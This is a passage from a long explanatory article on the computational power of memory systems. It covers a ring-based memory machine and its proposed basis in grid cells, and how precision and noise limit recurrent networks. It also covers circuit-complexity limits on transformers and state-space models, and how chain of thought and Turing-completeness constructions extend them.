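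No two of these lengths share a factor, so the five rings all return to 0 together only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps. Every step until then has its own combination, so 28 units are enough to mark 2,310 different moments. Rings of 4 and 6 would be a worse choice because both lengths are even, so the pair repeats after 12 steps instead of 24. A sixth ring of 13 would bring the total to 41 units and 30,030 moments.

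The 28 units supply only the addresses. The machine also has to store a record of each moment. The version with simulated neurons uses a separate cell to detect each combination, so 2,310 moments can take 2,310 of these cells.

The rest of the machine is a controller with a finite number of states. It can move a set of rings one or two steps forwards or backwards, or reset the set to 0. It doesn't receive the rings' position, only the record made the last time they were in that position. To reverse a string, it steps backwards through the records, and to copy one, it resets the rings and steps forwards again. The rings can also serve as a tape, with their combination as the position of the head and the latest record made at that combination as the symbol on that square.

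He and Wu prove that with unlimited counters, such a machine can simulate, step for step, any Turing machine with several tapes that reads one input symbol per step. If it can also take steps without reading input, it can simulate any Turing machine. With finite rings, the same rules work as long as the head stays within the rings' range. This meets Akhlaghpour's condition for a universal system, because the controller's rules don't depend on the size of the rings.

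### How the machine did on the fifteen tasks

He and Wu supplied the rings and the store, and trained only the controller, a recurrent network of 256 units. The machine had three sets of five rings. They trained it on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. They counted a task as solved if the machine got at least 99 per cent of the symbols right, averaged over three runs. It solved nine of the fifteen tasks, including five that no LSTM or transformer had solved. The table shows the percentage of correct symbols on some of the tasks, with the best published results in the first three columns and He and Wu's average in the last.

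| Task | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent network with a tape | He and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the number of 1s is odd | 100.0 | 52.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | 60.9 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Write a string twice | 57.6 | 75.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Add two binary numbers | 55.5 | 64.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Work out an expression with brackets | 59.2 | 34.9 | 95.4 | 27.0 |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 53.1 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 53.9 |
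| Sort five kinds of symbol | 99.3 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 58.9 |

He and Wu also trained LSTMs and transformers themselves. Among the runs that learned the task on strings of the training lengths, 27 of 30 for the new machine also worked on longer strings, compared with 12 of 19 for LSTMs and none of 19 for transformers. The comparison is slightly unequal because the new machine got up to six attempts to learn each task and the others got three. The transformers were also tiny, with five layers.

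The results are good evidence that the right kind of memory helps, but the machine's designers supplied that memory. The designers of the network with a tape, which solves the same five tasks, also helped it by letting its head jump by the length of the input. The failure isn't inherent to transformers, either. He and Wu cite a 2026 study in which transformers that marked positions with rotations of periods 5, 7, 11 and 13 copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols, the product of those periods.

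The result for expressions with brackets is the most awkward for the theory. He and Wu wrote a controller by hand that needs only one set of rings. It made no errors in tests of up to 1,000 symbols, but training never produced it. So the machine can carry out a procedure that it can't reliably learn, and the theory doesn't yet explain how a child learns such a procedure.

Multiplication fails for another reason. No machine of this kind can multiply numbers of every length if it must output each digit of the product before reading the next digits of the two numbers. In the benchmark, the machine reads both numbers first, but no known procedure can then produce the answer without extra steps. With extra steps, a hand-written multiplier got every test right up to length 100, where it needed 5,716 of them.

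### Reversing a million symbols

He and Wu tested whether the learned rules could use more memory. They took three machines that had learned to reverse strings of at most five symbols and gave them rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 units. Together, these 83 units can distinguish 1,062,347 moments. Without further training, all three machines reversed a string of a million symbols with no errors.

When the string is too long for the rings, the theory predicts how many errors the machine will make. With a range of 60 and a string of 120 random bits, the first 60 answers should be right. Each later answer comes from the wrong place and should be right half the time, so overall accuracy should be 75 per cent. Across 81 combinations of machine, range and length, the measured accuracy differed from the prediction by an average of 0.27 percentage points.

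Training on very short inputs often failed, though. Machines trained on strings of at most three symbols didn't learn to reverse long strings reliably, although strings longer than two symbols present no new situations. Machines trained to add on inputs of up to ten symbols were right at those lengths but got none of 256 sums of 100-bit numbers right, so they had learned a quus, a rule that matches addition only on shorter inputs. After training on up to twenty symbols, they got at least 99 per cent of those sums exactly right.

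The match also has to be exact. When He and Wu let the machine blend records from nearby positions, it still learned the short strings, but at 500 symbols its accuracy fell to between 48 and 71 per cent on every task that needed the store. A brain that matched its memories only roughly would also lose accuracy on long strings.

### From rings to brain cells

The mathematical theorems about rules and rings hold whatever brains turn out to be like. The link to neurons rests partly on simulation. He and Wu replaced each unit of the rings with 16 model neurons, so one set of five rings had 448 neurons, and ran the trained controllers on them. Without noise, the output was the same on all 1,920 test inputs, which were up to 500 symbols long. For the million-symbol reversals, they used ordinary software that represented the rings as whole numbers and stored the records in a lookup table.

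The idea that real brains contain this machine is a conjecture. He and Wu identify the rings with grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at regularly spaced points as an animal moves about, and the spacing differs between groups of grid cells, called modules. Place cells, which are hippocampal neurons that fire at particular places, would detect when the rings return to an earlier combination. The hippocampus would keep the records, and the prefrontal cortex would be the controller.

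Some of the evidence fits. The activity of a grid module has the shape of two combined rings, and rat pups already have this structure at ten days old, before their eyes open. Each grid spacing is about 1.4 to 1.7 times the next smaller one, and the lengths 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 have similar ratios. This is less informative, because a rival theory in which the range is only the largest spacing also predicts similar ratios.

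Other findings are harder to explain. Place cells can form a map even when grid cells have lost their regular pattern, and in young rats place cells appear before stable grids. In bats flying through a 200-metre tunnel, place cells fired at about five places each, at irregular distances. The researchers concluded that this was inconsistent with strong periodic input from grid cells. He and Wu reply that a place cell may respond to rings other than grid cells and may ignore a mismatch in one or two of them. That could be true, but the theory could then fit almost any map of place cells.

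The case of H.M., a patient who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation, is another difficulty for the theory. H.M. could still repeat short lists of digits, whereas the trained machines did no better than chance at reversing strings after He and Wu removed the machines' store. The theory is consistent with this if the prefrontal cortex can hold a few items by itself, but then only longer sequences can test the theory.

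### Results that would count against the theory

Experimenters can damage or disturb the rings an animal may have, though nobody can give a person larger ones. He and Wu list eight predictions, several of them about replay, in which place cells fire in sequence while an animal rests.

| Test | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage the lower or upper part of the medial entorhinal cortex | Lower damage shortens exact memory for sequences most, because the widest grids are there | Upper damage shortens it most, because more grid cells are there |
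| Compare brain activity at different positions in a long sequence | Positions a whole ring length apart look more alike | Similarity only falls with distance |
| Track activity while someone recalls a list backwards | The position steps down once for each item | The position runs up from the start before each item |
| Weaken the inhibition that sharpens place cells' responses | Exact memory shrinks to the product of the shorter rings | Its range stays the same |
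| Measure replay when the brain chemical acetylcholine is low | Replay runs faster the more neurons tire with use | Its speed doesn't depend on tiring |
| Record grid cells during replay in the hippocampus | They jump in step with the place cells | They stand still |
| Silence the medial or the lateral entorhinal cortex | Medial silencing impairs memory for order, lateral for how long ago | Either one impairs both |
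| Move an animal to a new room during a task | Prefrontal activity for the unfinished steps stays the same while the grids shift | That activity shifts too |

The damage experiment may not be decisive, because an animal might show no effect even if the theory is right. If it had the five rings from the simulations, losing the largest would still leave a range of 210 moments, which could be far more items than the animal can remember in order. A replay during which the grid cells' activity pattern didn't change would be much harder to explain away, and He and Wu accept that it would refute their claim that grid modules are the rings.

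## What finite precision and noise take away from neural networks

He and Wu's machine gains memory by adding units. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, gave the best-known proof that neural networks are universal. They designed a recurrent network that can compute anything a Turing machine can, with a fixed number of units and the tape stored in the digits of the units' values. Whether the proof applies to real networks depends on how many digits a real unit can keep.

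### A tape inside a number

Each unit in Siegelmann and Sontag's network has a value between 0 and 1. To compute it, the unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function σ, which changes totals below 0 to 0 and totals above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, σ(−0.3) = 0, σ(0.6) = 0.6 and σ(1.4) = 1.

The network represents the states of a finite automaton and two stacks, which together serve as a Turing machine's tape. It stores each stack as a single number with one base-4 digit for each bit, starting from the top. The digit is 1 if the bit is 0, and 3 if the bit is 1. A stack that holds 1, 0, 1 from the top down is therefore

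3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

An empty stack is 0. If a stack's value is *q*, the network can work with it by simple arithmetic:

| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Push a bit *b* | *q*/4 + *b*/2 + 1/4 | Pushing 1 onto the stack 0, 1 (which is 7/16) gives 7/64 + 3/4 = 55/64 |
| Read the top bit | σ(4*q* − 2) | For 55/64, the total is 23/16, which σ cuts to 1 |
| Pop the top bit *b* | 4*q* − 2*b* − 1 | 55/16 − 3 = 7/16 |
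| Check for an empty stack | σ(4*q*) | For 55/64, the total is 55/16, which σ cuts to 1, meaning "not empty" |

After the pop, reading again gives σ(7/4 − 2) = 0, which is the second bit.

With these digits, the value is always below 1/2 when a 0 is on top and at least 3/4 when a 1 is on top, and this gap lets a unit easily tell the two cases apart. In ordinary binary, by contrast, 0.0111111 and 0.1000000 are almost equal even though their first digits differ.

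The network updates its units four times for each step of the Turing machine. Starting from Minsky's seven-state universal machine, Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal network. Since no program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it ever prints a 0, no program can determine, for every network of this kind, whether a given unit ever reaches 0.

A network whose units can only be on or off is a finite automaton. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, reports a later result by Šíma that three units with unlimited precision are enough for universal computation, even if all the others are on-off units.

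### Twenty-six squares of tape

Each bit on the stack is stored as a base-4 digit, which takes up two bits of precision. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, so it can hold a stack of about 26 bits. If the network pushes more, rounding corrupts the bottom of the stack. Neural networks often use shorter numbers, such as 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant bits and can hold a stack of 12 bits.

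When the head reaches one end of the tape, a single stack holds the whole tape, so a head that can visit both ends has a tape of only about 26 squares. In double precision, the universal network doesn't have room for Turing's description of his 0101 machine, a 47-digit number that takes more than 150 bits.

Merrill points out other differences between the proof and practice. Recurrent networks usually take one step for each input symbol, while the universal network may need to run much longer. The stack code is also very sensitive to small changes in the weights, so training is unlikely to find it.

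### Weights with infinitely many digits

A year later, Siegelmann and Sontag (1993), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, allowed the weights to be any real numbers, including ones whose infinitely many digits follow no rule. They proved that such networks can compute functions no Turing machine can.

Suppose we number all the Turing machines and give a neural network a weight whose *n*th digit records whether the *n*th machine ever prints a 0. The network can answer Turing's undecidable question about any machine by reading the weight's digits in order until it reaches the right one. This is slow, because the number of digits it must read grows exponentially with the length of *n* in digits. With no time limit, for every yes-or-no question about strings, there is a network that can answer it. In polynomial time, meaning a number of steps up to some fixed power of the input's length,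 the networks can do exactly what an ordinary computer could do with a crib sheet of polynomial length for each length of input. Siegelmann and Sontag thought that even these networks probably couldn't solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

All the extra power comes from the weight. Whoever set it would already have to know the answers, which no machine can compute. Merrill notes that a network with such a weight takes infinitely many bits to describe, whereas an ordinary program takes finitely many.

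Siegelmann and Sontag answered that a spring's stiffness affects how it moves whether or not anybody can measure or compute its exact value, and that the constants in a brain might be similar. But they also proved that the first *T* steps of a network depend only on a number of digits of its weights proportional to *T*, so cutting off the weights after that many digits would give the same answers. No experiment of limited length could therefore show that a network had an infinitely precise weight, and if Bekenstein's limit is right, nothing the size of a brain could store one.

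### How noise removes memory

The values in an electronic or biological network also vary at random. This noise soon corrupts the stack code, because each pop multiplies both the value and any error in it by 4. After ten pops, an error of one millionth has grown to about 1, the whole range of the unit.

A different code might cope better, but there is a general limit. In the late 1990s Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces such networks to finite automata. They made these assumptions:

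- The network has a fixed number of units, whose values stay within fixed bounds.
- At every step, noise spreads the network's state smoothly over a range of other states.
- The network has to be right with a probability above one half by some fixed margin, and the margin must be the same for inputs of every length.

Under these conditions, real-valued weights and unlimited time don't help.

The proof resembles the one for mirrored strings. Because of the noise, an input string determines only a probability distribution over the network's possible states. If two strings lead to nearly the same distribution, the network can't reliably give them different answers later, because whatever comes next affects both distributions in the same way. Noise also smooths the distributions, so only a finite number of them can be clearly different within a bounded space. Each group of similar distributions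 then acts as one state of an automaton.

In *On probabilistic analog automata* (2003), Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann later reached the same limit under what they call "very mild conditions". Siegelmann therefore helped to prove that neural networks can compute more than Turing machines if they are infinitely precise, but far less if they are noisy.

How much of a finite automaton's power a network keeps depends on the noise. If the noise never moves a value by more than a small enough amount, the network can still imitate any given finite automaton without error. For instance, its units can use only values near 0 and 1, and return to the nearer one before errors build up.

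Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, so errors of any size are possible, though large ones are rare. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that networks with this kind of noise are weaker than finite automata. Except on a finite list of short strings, the network's answer can depend only on the last *r* symbols, for some fixed *r*. Such a network can't determine whether arbitrarily long strings began with a 0, which a finite automaton can do with three states.

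At every step there is at least some small probability *c* that the noise puts the network in a state unrelated to the one before. The effect of an early symbol on the answer is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − *c* at each step. To be right 90 per cent of the time about whether a string began with a 0, a network must answer yes with a probability of at least 90 per cent if it did and at most 10 per cent if it began with a 1, a difference of at least 80 percentage points. If *c* is 1 per cent, the difference after 23 steps can be at most 0.99²³, or about 79 points, so the network can no longer be that accurate.

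### How far this applies to neurons

Neurons are noisy, but how much the theorem by Maass and Sontag limits a brain's memory depends on the size of *c*. If *c* is one in a million, the first symbol could last for about 223,000 steps. If it is one in a trillion, the symbol could last for seven years at a thousand steps a second. The theorem doesn't separate brains from laptops, because it also applies to a laptop if the electrical noise in its circuits is Gaussian. The laptop then can't be relied on to keep a bit forever, although engineers have made the relevant probability extremely small.

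The noise theorems are stronger evidence against the idea that a brain could keep an unlimited tape in fine differences between values. Maass and Orponen's result covers networks of neurons that send brief pulses, or spikes, where the network's state is the exact times at which each neuron fired in a recent window of, say, 30 milliseconds. Exact times could in principle store any amount of information, but with noise only a finite number of firing patterns can be reliably told apart. This holds even if the noise in one neuron depends on the noise in another.

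Synapses have the same problem. *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity* (Cabessa, 2019) describes a network that can imitate any Turing machine by counting with the strengths of its synapses. A strength of 0 stands for zero, 1/2 for one, 3/4 for two, 7/8 for three and so on. The strength moves halfway towards 1 when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and goes back a step when they fire in the opposite order. In double precision this counter works up to 53. The next step rounds the strength to 1, where it stays, because the rule for going back subtracts the distance from 1, which is now zero. Noise in a synapse would make neighbouring counts indistinguishable much sooner.

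The theorems apply to systems with a fixed number of units, so they don't cover a system that can add parts, such as a person who can get more paper or, in Akhlaghpour's theory, a cell that lengthens its RNA. They also don't rule out a large memory made of many coarse parts, such as the self-sustaining patterns in Hilty and Miller's model, because a network with more units can have more clearly different states.

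### Learning to count

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) studies recurrent networks under more ordinary conditions, with limited precision and one step per input symbol. It compares LSTMs with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a similar design that many engineers considered nearly equivalent.

The two designs update their stored values differently:

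- LSTM: new value = *f* × old value + *i* × change
- GRU: new value = *z* × old value + (1 − *z*) × proposed value

At each step, the network sets the gates *f*, *i* and *z* to values between 0 and 1. An LSTM can count by keeping *f* and *i* at 1 and adding 1 to its stored value or subtracting 1 from it. A GRU takes a weighted average of its old value and a proposed value between −1 and 1, so the result never leaves that range. To count higher, it has to represent the counts with values that are closer together.

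Weiss and colleagues trained small networks of both kinds to recognise equal runs of letters, then tested them on longer runs. The last row shows their accuracy on 1,000 random strings, many of which differ from a correct string by only a letter or two.

| | As and Bs, LSTM | As and Bs, GRU | As, Bs and Cs, LSTM | As, Bs and Cs, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run in training | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
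| Where errors begin | Above 256 | Accepts one B too many above 38 | Above 100 | Accepts 9 As, 10 Bs and 12 Cs |
| Accuracy | 100% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The LSTMs had learned to count, but not perfectly. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 for each A and down by 0.98 for each B. After 100 of each, the counter is at 1 instead of 0, so the network treats the string as missing a B.

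Weiss and colleagues describe this ability as unbounded counting, although strictly speaking any counter with a fixed number of bits has a limit. If we keep adding 1 to a standard 32-bit floating-point number, it stops growing at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, because the next whole number needs another significant bit. This also resolves an apparent conflict with *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019), which proves that simple recurrent networks whose units output any positive total unchanged are exactly as powerful as finite automata at finite precision. Weiss and colleagues credit the same networks with unbounded counting. Both results are correct because only Weiss and colleagues let the counter grow.

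A counter uses precision very efficiently. With 24 bits it can count to 16 million, while Siegelmann and Sontag's stack holds only 12 symbols. Merrill compares idealized versions of the networks, in which values such as *f* and *z* are exactly 0 or 1. For an input of *n* symbols, a GRU's memory stays the same size, an LSTM's can grow to about log *n* bits, and the memory of a network with a built-in stack can grow to about *n* bits. Reversing a string requires about *n* bits, so this analysis fits the finding that LSTMs learn to count but can't reliably reverse strings.

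### Keeping track of five balls

State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network, designed partly to be faster than transformers on long texts. In each layer, the state *h* changes according to the rule

new *h* = *A* × old *h* + *B* × input,

where *A* and *B* are tables of numbers, or matrices. The rule only multiplies and adds, so a computer can combine many steps in advance instead of working through them one at a time.

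Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found that the two best-known designs, S4 and Mamba, give up some of the ability to keep track of a changing state in return for this speed. Their test case is to work out where each of five balls in a row ends up after a list of swaps. The balls have only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states, which needs seven bits of memory, can follow any number of swaps. But if some problems need circuits whose depth grows with the input, as is widely conjectured, neither S4 nor Mamba can do this for lists of every length with a fixed number of layers. The same limit applies to transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps.

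Tracking the swaps is hard because their order matters. Swapping places 1 and 3 and then places 3 and 5 turns ABCDE into CBEDA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives EBADC. To carry out a swap directly, a layer's matrix *A* must depend on the input and move numbers from one place to another. In S4, *A* is the same for every input. In Mamba, *A* varies with the input, but it only rescales each stored number separately, and the order of rescalings makes no difference. Merrill and colleagues proved that adding a few more layers doesn't solve this problem.

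In their experiments, simple recurrent networks learned the task with one layer, while S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers didn't learn it. These three also did worse than simple recurrent networks on easier tasks, though nobody knows whether they have a solution for those tasks. When Merrill and colleagues let the whole matrix depend on the input, a state-space model with one layer also learned to follow the swaps. They left open whether this would work in large language models.

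*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a redesigned network with the right matrices can track *n* objects with only *n* − 1 numbers. If we number the balls from 1 to 5 and store the first four in order, we can find the fifth by subtracting their sum from 15. The saving disappears if it is uncertain which swaps took place and the network has to store a separate probability for every arrangement. Five balls then require 120 numbers, and ten require 3,628,800.

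Training may still produce a poor method. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that on the same task with five objects, transformers, and to a lesser extent Mamba, learn largely separate solutions for each list length. Such a network can learn to follow ten swaps and still need most of the training it would take to learn eleven from scratch. Neither more precision nor less noise would fix this, because the task needs so little memory.

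### When precision counts as memory

Siegelmann and Sontag's proof of universality survives if we count precision as memory. Their network's weights are simple fractions that stay the same however long the numbers become, so a network with *p* bits in each value has about *p*/2 squares of tape, and more precision gives it more tape. Like the bracket-counting program, it meets Akhlaghpour's condition. (Proofs that transformers are universal have to account for precision too, though a transformer can also use text as its tape.)

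Increasing precision is a poor way to add memory, however. On a digital computer, a thousand-bit value takes a thousand ordinary memory cells, so the tape is really in the computer's memory. In an analog device or a brain, each extra bit on the stack requires the noise to be four times smaller. With 26 bits, two neighbouring values differ by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Paper is easier to extend because each new sheet costs the same as the last and doesn't have to be any cleaner.

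The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist. *Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still lists Turing completeness as a goal for a computer that consists entirely of a trained network. The researchers' prototypes generate video of a computer screen, and calculation is a major weakness. On one set of symbolic tests, the score rose from 4 to 83 per cent when the researchers changed the prompts. They conclude that the models are better at displaying what a prompt describes than at working things out.

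We can test a neural network as we would a computer, by giving it more memory without changing its program. Siegelmann and Sontag's network would then handle longer inputs. The LSTM that failed above 256 As probably wouldn't, because its errors come from what it learned to add and subtract. A counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98 would still reach the wrong total, however many digits it stored.

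## What extra steps and outside memory give a language model

A recurrent network has to store everything it keeps from earlier input in a fixed number of internal values. A transformer can instead refer back to any token in its context window. But it computes each new token in a fixed number of layers, so on long problems it has to write down intermediate results or store them outside the window.

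### One pass through the layers

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the positions before it, with the most weight on those that match best. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The computer can work on all positions at once, which makes transformers quick to train. But a text of a million tokens goes through the same number of layers as a text of ten, so a longer text adds parallel work without adding stages in which one result can build on another.

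*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares one such pass to a circuit of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a depth that stays the same for every input length *n*. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

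Every problem that a transformer can solve in one pass provably belongs to TC⁰, provided that each internal value has a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the text. That is enough bits to store a position in the text. Attention has to average up to *n* numbers, which circuits of majority gates can do at constant depth because these gates can count. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be simulated by a circuit of fixed depth.

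TC⁰ includes some tasks that no finite automaton can do, such as multiplying numbers of any length. But it probably doesn't include tracking five balls through a long list of swaps, which a finite automaton can do with 120 states. The automaton has very little memory, but it takes a step for every symbol, whereas a TC⁰ circuit has many gates arranged in only a few stages. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any network as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. S4 and Mamba fit this pattern, since they also have trouble tracking the five balls.

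### Why five balls need more depth

A circuit doesn't need much depth to follow the balls. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so we can combine 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements, then 256, and so on until one is left after ten rounds. A circuit of two-input gates can do this at a depth proportional to log *n*. Theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve NC¹.

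David Barrington proved in 1986 that this is also one of the hardest problems in NC¹, because any other problem in the class can be rewritten as a list of rearrangements of five balls. His proof uses rearrangements to build an AND gate. Suppose one list of moves carries out rearrangement *a* if condition A is true and otherwise leaves the balls alone, and another list does the same with *b* and condition B. We do the first list, then the second, then undo the first, then undo the second. The balls end up in a new order if both conditions are true, and otherwise the moves cancel out. This works as long as doing *a* then *b* gives a different result from doing *b* then *a*.

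With five balls, we can choose *a* and *b* so that the result is a rearrangement of the same type, which can go into another AND. Four or fewer balls aren't enough, because everything cancels out after at most three levels. Each level of ANDs makes the list four times as long, so a circuit ten levels deep becomes a list of about a million moves.

So if constant-depth circuits could follow five balls, they could solve everything in NC¹. Most theorists believe they can't, but this is hard to prove. In August 2026 it was still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem in P (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

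Merrill and colleagues show that the same problem arises in running Python code that swaps the entries of a list, and in tracking a chessboard when each move gives only the starting square and the destination. It also arises in the shell game, where a player has to follow objects as somebody moves them around. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following them is just as hard when only neighbouring objects change places.

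We don't need the conjecture if a transformer's precision is fixed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that one pass of such a model stays within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't determine, for strings of every length, whether the number of 1s is odd. A model that could follow swaps could do this by treating each 1 as a swap of the first two balls and checking at the end whether they are back in place. So no transformer with fixed precision can follow lists of swaps of every length in one pass.

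These theorems are about ever longer inputs, so a model may still manage short ones. If a model combines moves in pairs, each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so 20 layers could in principle handle about a million. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained on the task learn this method. The researchers changed the first move in a list, then restored the original internal values at some positions and layers to see which values the answer depended on. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which leaves 60 of the 120 arrangements, and then used pairing to find the right one. These models were less reliable on long lists.

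The theory is also relevant to short inputs. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn the odd-or-even task on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought lets the model do the swaps one at a time. Starting from ABCDE, it can write CBADE after swapping places 1 and 3, then CBEDA after swapping places 3 and 5. Each pass needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap, however many swaps there are.

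Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without intermediate steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, as expected from guessing one of five numbers. With intermediate steps, even models with few layers learned the task. As a control, other models had to predict the intermediate arrangements during training but couldn't read them back. These models did much worse, although they had the same information to learn from. Writing out the steps helps because the text returns a finished result to the first layer. This also explains an older finding that models do no better when they write a row of dots before answering, since dots carry no results.

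The gain depends on how long the chain is compared with the input length *n*:

| Length of the chain | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything a finite automaton can, but nothing a linear bounded automaton can't |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

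A chain whose length is proportional to log *n* adds so little because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. With an input of a million tokens and a chain of 20 bits, there are only about a million possible chains. The circuit keeps the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it.

For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. To find out which symbol is now under the head, the model:

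1. adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position
2. finds the last time the head was at that position
3. reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

He and Wu's machine does the same thing with its rings when it looks up the latest record made at the current position.

Attention makes step 2 awkward because it produces averages instead of totals. If the head is on square 3, the model gets 3/10 after ten steps but 3/7 after seven. Merrill and Sabharwal fix the mismatch by also keeping 1/10 and 1/7. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/7, 1/7) both point in the same direction as (3, 1), so scaling each to length 1 makes them identical.

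In the other direction, an ordinary computer can imitate, in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, a transformer that writes *t* tokens, since each new token may depend on all the earlier ones. A transformer with a chain of polynomial length can therefore solve only problems in P. If P ≠ NP, no such transformer can solve every satisfiability problem.

The result for P assumes that the window holds the input and the entire chain, and that the precision grows with the logarithm of their combined length. It also assumes that attention puts all its weight on the best match, or shares it equally among ties, whereas real transformers give every token some weight. Li, Liu and colleagues avoid the growing precision with a construction in which each token of the chain is the output of one gate in a circuit, so *T* tokens can imitate *T* gates. But the codes that mark each position in the text determine which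 gates to connect, and somebody has to supply new codes for each input length, like the crib sheets in Siegelmann and Sontag's work.

Once the chain of thought is at least as long as the input, making it substantially longer lets transformers solve new problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, on inputs of length *n*, transformers can solve some problems with about *n*^2.2 tokens that they can't solve with about *n*², and the same holds for any larger exponent in place of 2.2. The usual proof of the time hierarchy theorem needs a machine that can imitate any other, but Le and colleagues saw no natural way for one transformer to take another as its input, so they used Turing machines instead. Transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, and combining these simulations with the time hierarchy theorem shows that transformers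 can solve more problems with *n*¹⁸ tokens than with *n*². If they could solve no more with *n*^2.2 tokens than with *n*², then padding inputs with extra symbols would show that they could solve no more with *n*^2.4 than with *n*^2.2. Repeating this step up to *n*¹⁸ would contradict the earlier result.

### Are transformers Turing-complete?

A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function that some Turing machine can compute, it contains a system that can compute it too. Researchers have repeatedly proved that transformers with unlimited chains of thought are Turing-complete. In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues did so for a transformer that calculates with exact fractions, however many digits these have. Later constructions need less precision, but each of them has to let something else grow:

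| Construction | What the window has to hold | Bits per internal value | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues (2019) | The input and the whole chain | Unlimited | Attention only to the best matches |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | The input and the whole chain | Proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps | Attention only to the best matches |
| Li and Wang | As much as the Turing machine's tape | Constant | Several tokens for each step of the machine |
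| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | The input and an exponentially long chain | Proportional to the number of steps | Far too slow to use |
| Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) | The input and the whole chain, or only the tape if the model writes summaries | Almost constant | More layers for longer runs |

Jiang and colleagues use ordinary attention and the same transformer for every input. But if a chain doubled in length with each step of the Turing machine, imitating 50 steps would take about 10¹⁵ tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this construction's precision as logarithmic, which sounds much better than the table's entry. The two descriptions can agree, because the logarithm of an exponentially long chain's length is proportional to the number of Turing machine steps.

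Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, try to stay closer to the models people use. Ordinary attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong tokens, and in a long text these small weights add up. Brösamle and Eckstein restrict the main internal values to −1, 0 and 1 so that the right token's score is well above the others. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for their model up to about 10³⁸ tokens. However, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

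They then trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic trial and error. Models that wrote everything in one long chain failed once the chain passed a certain length. Models of the same size that regularly replaced their notes with a summary reliably solved very hard Sudokus. Making the model bigger helped with long chains, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. These results fit their theory better than theories that require precision to grow, though they come from only one task.

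Most of these proofs build a separate transformer for each Turing machine. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a single transformer that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program. The program is a list of simple instructions, such as "move left on tape A" or "jump to instruction 12 if the square holds a 0". The model carries them out one by one and records each step in its chain of thought. This design is much closer to Turing's universal machine, although its precision must still grow with the logarithm of the input length and the running time.

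### One system or a series of systems

Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that nearly all of these proofs are about a scaling family, a series of transformers whose window or precision grows with the input. Companies instead offer a fixed system, made up of one model with the same weights, window and precision for every input, plus a context manager for texts that don't fit. Akhlaghpour made much the same objection in a 2024 blog post.

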